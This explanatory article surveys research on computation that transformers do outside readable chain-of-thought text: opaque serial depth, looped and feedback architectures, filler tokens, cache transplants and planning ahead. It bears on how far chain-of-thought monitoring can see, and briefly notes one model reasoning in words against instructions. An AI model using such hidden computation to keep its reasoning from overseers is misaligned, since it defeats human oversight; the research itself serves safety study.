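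The claim that TC⁰ leaves out problems like the cups is a conjecture, though most theorists believe it. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Real inputs also have a maximum length, and 60 layers may be enough to handle it. However, Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including one much like the cups. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

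### Two-step questions

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) looked for this limit in existing language models, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To continue correctly, a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. The models identified Lennon in early layers and began the second step only in later ones. Each layer has its own weights, so by the time a model identifies Lennon, it may have already passed the layers that could supply his wife's name.

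Biran and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching they call back-patching, in which they took the vector at some position from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the network run on from there. In the best case, this corrected the answers to more than half of the questions a model had got wrong. A question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and picking out a combination that works requires knowing the answer. Still, the corrections required no outside facts, only a second run of an intermediate result through layers it had already passed.

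An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reported by Inc. Russia in November 2026, found that newer models can increasingly solve complex tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps. OpenAI attributes the decline in readable reasoning partly to the models' growing ability and partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation.

Longer chains probably explain only a small part of this. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, the newer models mostly do more within a similar depth. Developers can train for this directly by teaching a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one pass.

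It is hard to measure how much a model can do without writing tokens. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a model may fail a test of this ability because it isn't trying, and that fine-tuning it to try may teach it something new.

### Changing a written value

If written tokens carry results from one pass to the next, changing a written result should change what follows. Zhu and colleagues tested this in their 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using multiplication of long numbers and dynamic programming, which builds a final result from a table of intermediate ones.

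To multiply 37 by 24, a model might write 37 × 4 = 148 and 37 × 20 = 740, then add them to get 888. If someone changes 148 to 158, a model that reads the written value should answer 898. Zhu and colleagues changed values at random in this way, and the later steps and the final answer changed to match. They also removed everything from the chains of thought except the intermediate results, and the models did about as well.

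The test shows that the result passes through the changed token. It doesn't separate text from activations, because changing a token also changes the keys and values at its position and later ones. Models also sometimes used shortcuts that bypassed the written values, so a chain of thought on such a task doesn't always include everything the model used.

Zhu and colleagues also stored the intermediate results as vectors instead of digits, which made no difference to performance. So an intermediate result has to return to the bottom of the network, but it doesn't have to be text. Several recent designs make use of this.

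### Measuring the hidden part of a computation

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose comparing designs by opaque serial depth, a finer measure than the number of layers because layers vary in complexity. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step people can interpret, such as a written token. Length is the number of simple operations in sequence, each with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers has length two, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.

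Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. For Gemma 3 4B and a text of T tokens, they calculate a depth of at most

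6,036 + 10 × log₂T

With 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, this is 6,036 + 170 = 6,206. Longer text takes slightly more steps because attention has to add up contributions from more positions, but doubling the text adds only ten steps.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, they get at most 73 steps for each of the 22 local layers and 79 for each of the 4 global ones, a total of 1,922 before the input and output stages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the same model at 4,490, so the absolute numbers mean little, and the measure is more useful for comparing models counted in the same way. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

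Both counts are upper limits, because a shorter way to compute the same function may exist and because a model may use much less sequential computation than its design permits.

Deciding which steps count as interpretable is harder. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several passes, carrying both text and vectors from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its sequential depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret what is carried between passes, and 1.1 times if they can.

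Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. A token counts as interpretable if it got its meaning from training on material that people understand, and the developers haven't added new kinds of output or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. By this rule, DiffusionGemma is deep. A model whose chain of thought has become garbled through ordinary training still counts as shallow, even though nobody may be able to read its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this weakness because they want a number that a company can calculate before it trains a model.

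### Designs that send activations back down

For an example with 60 layers and 100 positions, the table gives the longest chain of layer steps that doesn't pass through a readable token. The length depends heavily on the design.

| Design | Longest hidden chain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Looped transformer that runs all its layers twice | 120 |
| Older recurrent network with 60 layers | about 160 |
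| Transformer that feeds its top vector back to the bottom | 6,000 |

In older recurrent networks, a result can move to the next position without going up a layer. The steps across positions therefore add to the steps up through the layers, giving about 60 + 100 sequential steps. When a model instead feeds the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer, the two numbers multiply, giving about 60 × 100.

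A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before it writes a token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an example in Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights. Astra reportedly loops part of its network too. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

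Running the layers in a fixed number of loops raises the limit on sequential computation between written tokens but doesn't remove it. That changes if the loops share one KV cache, as LessWrong user MBaert explains in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument*. The first loop at a new position can then read what the last loop computed at earlier positions, so the chain of hidden computation can grow with every token. The model still has to write tokens to add positions, but they could be filler.

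COCONUT, a design from Meta, skips the token during reasoning and feeds the top layer's vector straight back in as the next input. A program could still recompute all the vectors from the prompt and the number of steps. But the text doesn't grow while the model reasons, so Levy and colleagues' description of a function that appends one token per cycle no longer fits.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the token and adds the vector. With h for the top vector at the previous position and e for the embedding of the token just written, the next input is

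Wʰh ⊙ σ(Wᵍe)

Here Wʰ and Wᵍ are matrices of learned weights, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token controls how much of each part of the vector gets through. The longest chain can reach 6,000 steps, the same as in an ordinary model that writes tokens, but it no longer has to pass through the choice of a token.

Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion weights this way, adding feedback only near the end of training. The table compares one of the models, after it was trained to follow instructions, with its feedback off and on. The last column shows an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text, though the feedback model needed about 1.5 times the computation.

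| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.1% | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 45.4% | 49.0% | 46.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 45.7% | 46.4% | 44.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.2% | 41.4% | 40.3% |

The gains are modest but appear on all four tests. Before the instruction training, the models also often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if the vectors carry some of the information an ordinary model has to write down.

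The feedback also adds the previous top vector to the state a program must keep for the next step, along with the cache and the latest token.

Feeding each column's top vector into the next column also makes the text a less convenient substitute for the cache. A program that processes a saved reply in the normal way leaves out this feedback and gets the wrong cache. It can rebuild the right one by processing the reply one token at a time, if it knows where the prompt ended and the feedback began. To save time, Wang and colleagues run all positions in parallel without feedback, then run them again with each top vector fed to the next position. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes brought the keys and values to within about 1.2% of the originals, and the top-ranked next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Using the recorded vectors still left an error of about 1%, so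 most of the remaining error came from ordinary numerical differences.

The top vector may not be the best one to send back. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of different blocks in two models. Predictions were best when they sent back the output of the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in the other. They suggest that the top vector is specialised for predicting the next token, a token the next position receives anyway.

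In the paper's own design, each step inside a layer can also read the outputs of the same step and all deeper steps at the previous position. This raised the average accuracy of a model with four billion weights on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1% more computation per token. A version that reads only the same step and the next three kept about 90% of the improvement in prediction. It still removes the fixed limit, because a result can drop back three steps at each new position and then go up again, so the hidden chain gets longer with every token.

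Other designs still have the model reason in written tokens, but people can't read them. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added tokens with no meaning in any human language and trained models to reason in them. During part of the training, the model reads a normal chain of thought, writes a sequence of the new tokens, and then answers without access to the chain of thought. The finished models reason in the new tokens from the start. They did about as well as models that reason in words, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

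A program can rebuild such a model's cache from its tokens as easily as it can for any other transformer. On Levy and colleagues' view, the text is therefore just as much the state as before, although a person sees only a row of arbitrary symbols. Sheffield and colleagues count all of these tokens as part of the hidden chain.

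## Whether positions with empty text do useful work

The new tokens of Ramji and colleagues mean nothing to a reader, but the model chooses each one, so the sequence can differ from problem to problem. Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots, that researchers put between question and answer. The row is the same for every problem, so someone who sees only the dots learns nothing about the problem. If the vectors at those positions contain a number specific to one problem, that number is in the activations and not in the dots.

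At each dot, the network runs all its layers again and can attend to the question. This adds computation but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of sequential steps. That is why the network can't feasibly use dots alone to determine whether a long row of bits has an odd number of ones, as *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves for a simplified transformer. Dots might still let the network do more computations in parallel and store more of their results.

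### From no effect to a large one

In 2023, replacing written reasoning with dots seemed to be useless. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on a model with 175 billion weights, using dots up to the length of the longest chain of thought for each question. Written reasoning had raised the model's accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%. Dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight sets of questions, and they lowered it slightly on two.

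A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use dots. The task was to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits, added separately in each position, give sums ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A list of 12 numbers has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. At each dot, the model can add one pair in one layer and search for a matching third number in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. On lists of 12, a small model with four layers got 100% right with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing.

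The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. Dots didn't help when Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, or on reasoning in which each step depended on the one before. Ordinary written reasoning is mostly sequential in this way, so they doubted that the language models of the time would benefit from dots.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained a model with a billion weights using a special "pause" token. With pauses in both the main training and fine-tuning, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 percentage points on one set of reading questions but only one point on school mathematics. Pauses in fine-tuning alone gave mixed results. Ordinary full stops did not help a model that had never trained with pauses, which agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding.

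Large models later began to benefit without any such training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported this in 2025 and 2026 for several commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which summarizes his results, reports that counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three facts in a row. Greenblatt also found that repeating the question helps, though a repeated question isn't empty text.

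It isn't clear that size made the difference. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested four open models on multiple-choice questions and found gains of up to 12.4 points from adding spaces, line breaks, full stops and the like. The smaller models gained more than Qwen2.5 14B. But prompt layout can greatly affect accuracy on such questions, so some of these gains may have little to do with extra computation.

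### Four tasks for two large open models

Greenblatt's models were closed, so nobody outside the companies could examine their activations. Brauer and colleagues used two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). They told the models to answer at once, without reasoning in words, and showed them five solved examples containing the same filler. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

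| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In the last task, a problem might set *bec* to 50 and *cad* to twice *bec* minus 21, add some irrelevant variables, and ask for twice *cad* minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. (Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version.) The task doesn't require recalling facts, so better access to memorised facts can't explain the gain.

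Counting filler turned 9% of all of DeepSeek V3's answers on sums of two facts from wrong to right. Since the model's net gain was small, the filler must also have turned many answers from right to wrong.

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler when the task was to add a number to one fact, while scrambled numbers or letters scored about ten points lower. Filler before the question gave no gain. This is what one would expect if the model uses the filler positions to work on the problem, because the causal mask stops positions before the question from receiving any information from it.

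The researchers supplied the filler in most of these tests, but a model can also write it. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in words, wrote the requested filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting.

### What the dots read and what they contain

In every condition, the answer position gave 70 to 90% of its attention to the instructions and the solved examples. Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention from the answer to the question reached 15.8% at layer 40. Adding filler dots reduced this to 3 or 4%, and 13 to 18% went to the dots, depending on the filler's length. The filler positions gave 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions gave about a fifth of theirs to earlier ones. With filler, most of the information that otherwise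 goes directly from the question to the answer seems to pass through the dots.

To find out what the dots contain, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It multiplies the residual stream at some layer by the unembedding matrix, after the usual rescaling, and ranks the tokens by their scores. The top-ranked token at a dot might be "79", even though the network never outputs anything at that position.

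In one example, the model had to add the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35). It got the sum wrong without filler and right with it. With filler, the prompt could end with "bromine?", then ten dots, then "Answer:".

The column above the first dot starts from the embedding of a dot, which is the same in every problem. Attention then brings in information from the question. At the first few dots, the logit lens typically ranks 77 highest. This number isn't in the prompt, so the model must have recalled it. At later dots, 35 ranks highest. The sum, 112, appears in the last layers just before the answer. It has to appear in later layers than 77 and 35 because the network can add them only once it has both. The answer position attends to the dots, and the model writes 112.

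This order is an average over hundreds of problems, and few single runs are likely to follow it so neatly. One analysis of DeepSeek V3 with ten dots ranked numbers by their pooled scores from all the dots and the upper half of the layers. The two atomic numbers took the top two places in 34% of the cases the model answered correctly and 55% of those it answered wrongly. The rate was lower for correct answers because the sum sometimes took one of those places. It did so in 22% of the correct cases and 2% of the wrong ones. So when the model failed, it had usually recalled both atomic numbers but not added them.

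Brauer and colleagues get much higher rates, 82% for DeepSeek V3 and 90% for Kimi K2, by giving the 50 highest-ranked tokens to another language model and asking it to identify the first model's two numbers. These rates are less direct evidence. When they replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the second model still identified both true numbers in 39% of the DeepSeek cases, presumably because the list also included names of elements. When the list contained no names, the second model did about as well as the plain ranking.

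The systems of equations avoid this problem, since a made-up variable offers no hints. In the cases that DeepSeek V3 got right, the middle value (79 in the example above) was among the two highest-ranked numbers 82% of the time.

When the model wrote out its steps on the same task, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered at once, but they were spread over many positions. Judging by these averages, dots give the model more positions to use in its usual single pass but don't make that pass longer.

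### Moving the dots from one problem to another

The logit lens can find a number that the model doesn't use. To test whether the answer depends on what is stored at the dots, Brauer and colleagues transplanted cache entries between runs. They ran the model on two problems that had the same filler and the same number to add but a different fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128) and Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (42 + 93 = 135). Then they replaced the keys and values at the filler positions of one run, the target, with those of the other, the donor. If the target is the Mozart problem, its text is still about Mozart, but the keys and values at the dots come from the Kierkegaard run.

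Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the ranking of candidates for the next token. Even 96th is high in a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, probably because the model expects some number at this point. The model wrote the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where the donor run had been right and the target run wrong.

For the systems of equations, the researchers used 409 pairs with the same arithmetic in the question but different middle values. The donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of pairs, but it became the donor's answer in only 6%. A change to a third number shows only that disturbing the dots can cause errors. The donor's answer rising in rank is better evidence, because that answer depends on a value that only the donor's dots could supply.

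For sums of two facts, Brauer and colleagues also transplanted only some of the filler positions. If the target problem is iridium plus bromine (77 + 35 = 112), a suitable donor is gold plus bromine (79 + 35 = 114). Only the first fact differs, so any shift towards 114 must come from it. The logit lens had shown the first number at 12 of the 53 filler positions and the second at 16, with some overlap. The table shows how far the donor's answer rose from its starting rank of about 90th when the researchers transplanted these positions or the others.

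| Fact that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained | Donor's answer written |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where the lens finds it | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where the lens finds it | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions thus account for 93% of the effect of the first fact, and 16 for 85% of the effect of the second. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the text at all 53 positions is filler and a reader could not tell from it which 12 matter a lot for the first fact and which 41 matter little. The result also supports the logit lens, which the researchers had used to choose the positions beforehand.

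Still, most transplants didn't swap the answer. One likely reason is that the target's question stays in place. At the answer position, the model can still attend to "iridium" in the question while the dots supply 79, and the conflict may well produce a muddled result. Li's transplants of punctuation marks had a much stronger effect on whether a model cancelled an order, but that model was choosing between two actions, whereas the correct sum is one number among many. The results suggest that the dots hold part of the information the answer depends on and the question supplies the rest.

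The tasks also favour the method, because each problem has an intermediate result that is a number or a name, which the logit lens can detect as a token. A plan, a vague suspicion or a set of weighted possibilities might not correspond to a token. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to problems that divide cleanly into steps, and they point out that the method can't detect computation in attention patterns or in parts of the vectors that the unembedding ignores.

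### Gains without access to the question

A row of dots also changes the prompt in ways unrelated to extra computation. It puts the answer further from the question and may act as a cue about what kind of reply to give. It also takes some attention weight away from the other positions, because the weights add up to one. If those positions were a distraction, the answer could improve even though the dots contain nothing about the problem.

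Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found signs that positions with empty text can do useful work. They tested 13 models on arithmetic with and without counting from 1 to 100. With counting, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with several operations and from 71.8% to 81.8% on products of two four-digit numbers. GLM-5 didn't clearly improve on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is unreliable because that model often reasoned in words against instructions, and excluding those replies probably left mainly the easier problems.

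The effect of filler depended heavily on its kind and varied between models. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt performance most without solved examples helped most with five or ten. Lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero because the model wrote very long answers instead of short ones. This drop reflects a change in the model's behaviour rather than a failure of computation.

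The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that models use filler to work on the problem comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples. Counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked attention from the filler positions to everything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. The block makes the activations at the filler positions the same for every problem, so nearly all of the gain must come from something other than work on the problem at those positions.

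In other tests, filler seems to have held information about the specific problem. Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in short pieces of code, and trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the model's activations. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70% of the time when the filler was a list of animals, compared with 56% without filler and 55% with Fibonacci numbers. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The list of animals also helped the model much more on this task than the Fibonacci numbers did.

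They then inserted the activations for animals into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. At layers 0 to 30, this recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of filler, and they conclude that the benefit arises early. But replacing the vectors at the lowest layers is nearly the same as replacing the words, because all the layers above compute from those vectors. The decline at higher layers is more informative, with recovery falling to 79% at layer 40, 40% at layer 60 and nothing at layer 70. This would make sense if most of the information passes from the filler to later positions somewhere between layers 30 and 70, since a replacement after that can't change what has already passed.

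The masking test doesn't invalidate the transplant results. Donor and target had the same filler at the same positions, so changes in distance or a general shift of attention can't explain why one particular answer rose. But the transplants don't show how much of the accuracy gain comes from the values at the dots. A model could retrieve 77 through the dots without this improving its accuracy, while the gain came from something else. Putting filler before the question is a partial check, since it adds tokens that can't attend to the problem. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from it, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 1.6 points on multiplication, compared with 8.9 from the same filler after the question. The check is only partial because filler before the question doesn't separate the question from the answer, as filler after it does. A more direct test would block attention from the dots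 to the question on the two-fact sums and the systems of equations, and measure how much of the gain remains.

Filler can also help with a second task. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. When the product was odd, the model followed this rule 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% of the time with counting as filler. Its other products were equally accurate with and without filler. Filler gave no clear gain on two harder rules, based on remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

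### The reply from the text view

All of this fits the view that the text is the state. If a program deletes the cache for the iridium question and runs the model again on the same question and the same dots, 77 and 35 reappear at the same positions. Levy and colleagues even allow that filler can help, because every additional token increases what the network can compute in one cycle by a fixed amount, whatever the token is. They treat a row of dots as a slightly longer input to the same function.

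The transplants don't refute this view, which is about caches that the model would compute from its input text. The model wouldn't compute a cache that combines a question about Mozart with dots from a run about Kierkegaard.

But the reply gives up Levy and colleagues' explanation of why written tokens are useful, which is that a model encodes results in them and builds on those results later. A model encodes nothing in dots that are the same for every problem. The text supplies the question and the number of dots, and the value 77 gets from the dots to the answer only through keys and values.

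The transplant results fit only the corrected version of their whiteboard story, in which you reread the board from the beginning and each added dot gives you another moment to think and a place to return to. In the original version, adding dots would be pointless, because each time you would face the same problem with one more dot after it.

Recomputation also takes more work here than it does for a written result. If the model had written "iridium is 77", a new pass over the text could copy the number, but after a row of dots it has to retrieve 77 again.

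## Whether earlier positions prepare for tokens not yet written

When a row of dots follows the question about iridium, the right prediction at most of the dots is another dot. Recalling the number 77 at those dots doesn't improve that prediction and helps only when the model reaches the answer. Training scores a language model on the probability it gives to the next token, so it may seem odd that it would learn to do work at one position that helps only at a later one.

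Claims that earlier positions prepare for later tokens vary in strength. If a model is about to write a line of verse ending in "rabbit", a simple classifier might predict that word from an activation at the start of the line, but this doesn't show that the activation influences the word. Testing for influence requires changing only that activation and checking whether the word changes. Even if it does, the activation may exist for another reason, such as helping to predict the next token. Testing whether training produced the activation for the sake of the later word requires changing the training.

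### How an error at one position changes another

During training, the network predicts the next token at every position of a text. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token, so a lower probability gives a higher loss. The training program adds up the losses and calculates the gradient, which describes how the total would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the total.

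A prediction at the second position depends on the keys and values at the first, so the gradient of the second loss runs back through attention into the first position's computation. Suppose the network computes h = 3w at the first position, where w is a weight, and doesn't use h for the prediction there. The second position reads h with an attention weight of 0.5 and should output 6. Its squared error is

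(0.5 × 3w − 6)² = (1.5w − 6)²

If w is 2, the error is 9 and the gradient is 2 × (3 − 6) × 1.5 = −9. A negative gradient means raising w lowers the error, so training raises w until it reaches 4 and h is 12. At the first position, the network has learned to compute a number that the prediction at that position never uses.

A real network has the same weights at every position, but one can imagine a separate copy θᵢ for each position i. With ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the full gradient is the sum of the terms

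∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ for all i ≤ j

The terms with i = j adjust a position for its own prediction, and those with i < j adjust it for later ones. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured both parts of the gradient over the training of Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million weights. The part for current predictions was consistently larger, despite having far fewer terms.

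### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why earlier activations contain information useful at later positions. In pre-caching, a position computes something because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the position's own prediction, as with the number h above. In the breadcrumbs explanation, a position computes only what helps its own prediction, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. For example, after "The chef put down his", representing the scene as a kitchen helps the network predict "knife", and later positions can use that representation too.

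To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained models without the gradient terms for later predictions, which they call myopic training. Later positions can still read the earlier residual streams, but the program treats those streams as fixed numbers. In the example with h, the gradient for w would be zero and w would stay at 2. Formally, weights θ̃ are myopic if θ = θ̃ gives the lowest possible value of

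ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ̃, θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

In each term, the weights at earlier positions are fixed at θ̃, and only those at the current position may change. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary model. If breadcrumbs explain everything, the gap is close to zero.

In myopic training, later losses can still adjust the matrices that turn an earlier stream into keys and values, because Wu and colleagues count those matrices as part of the later position's computation. A myopic model can therefore learn to pass on whatever an earlier stream contains, but it can't learn to add anything to that stream to improve later predictions.

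They first tried the method on a task designed to require pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The model should output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions if it is on. A two-layer network can do well by computing each position's sine in the first layer, although it isn't part of that position's own answer, and adding up the ten previous sines in the second. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

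The table shows the error, scaled for how often the switch is on. A model that always answers zero would score 1.26.

| How often the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

When the switch is on 1% of the time, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines anyway. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. After the first layer, a probe could recover each position's own sine but not those of earlier positions. A weighted sum can't turn x into sin(10x), so the network, not the probe, must have computed the sine.

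Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training, and myopic training achieved 94% of that reduction, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In another test, a new model read the streams of the finished ordinary model and optimised only its own predictions. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model apparently loses very little accuracy on its current predictions by preparing for later ones.

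The same network relied more on preparation when Wu and colleagues trained it to multiply. When multiplying a seven-digit number by a four-digit number, it reached 96% accuracy with ordinary training and 60% with myopic training. Padding the numbers with extra zeros as filler helped the ordinary model but hurt the myopic one.

They also fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights in both ways. From 70 million weights upward, the gap grew with size, and they conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The trend is suggestive, but these models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn what that training taught them. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for long preparation, and even the largest model has about 350 times fewer weights than Kimi K2.

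### A rhyme at the line break

Later studies have mostly searched trained models for signs of a particular future word. In the best-known example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

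To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers built a substitute for the model's feed-forward steps from 30 million features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The word "it" had activated features for its sound, which had activated the "rabbit" and "habit" features.

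Lindsey and colleagues then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal and "a powerful" to a habit. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at different positions, one at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break.

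In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added a representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its next line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. Adding a word shows that later positions respond to whatever is represented at the line break. Suppressing one is better evidence of how the model normally works, because it removes something the model had computed by itself.

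The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method misses some of these features or the model doesn't always choose a word in advance. More generally, they say the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes.

The text up to the line break doesn't contain the word "rabbit", but a program could recompute the "rabbit" features from that text, as it could any other activations.

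The experiment also doesn't show whether the features come from pre-caching or breadcrumbs. A likely last word may help the model predict how the line begins, in which case the features are already useful at the line break. Telling the two apart would require training a comparable model without the gradient from later positions.

### Information that is present but unused

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method to look for the same behaviour in 23 open models with one to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and subtracted the first average from the second. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activation at a single position steers the model towards the second rhyme. For instance, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with a line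 ending "where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "bathed in a golden light" instead.

When steered, most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the right one without steering. To check whether steering had also changed the rest of the line, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the rhyme word and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the new rhyme about as often as it restored the original rhyme in unsteered lines. The words before the rhyme must therefore have made the new rhyme more likely.

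They found a similar effect in answers to questions. If a model is going to answer "an eye", it has to write "an" before the noun. Steering at the question mark towards a noun like "heart" made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent in all 23 models.

However, most of the rhyme results can be explained without a plan at the line break. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the activation at "wing" to resemble "light" effectively changes the word the second line has to rhyme with, and any later position can attend to that word.

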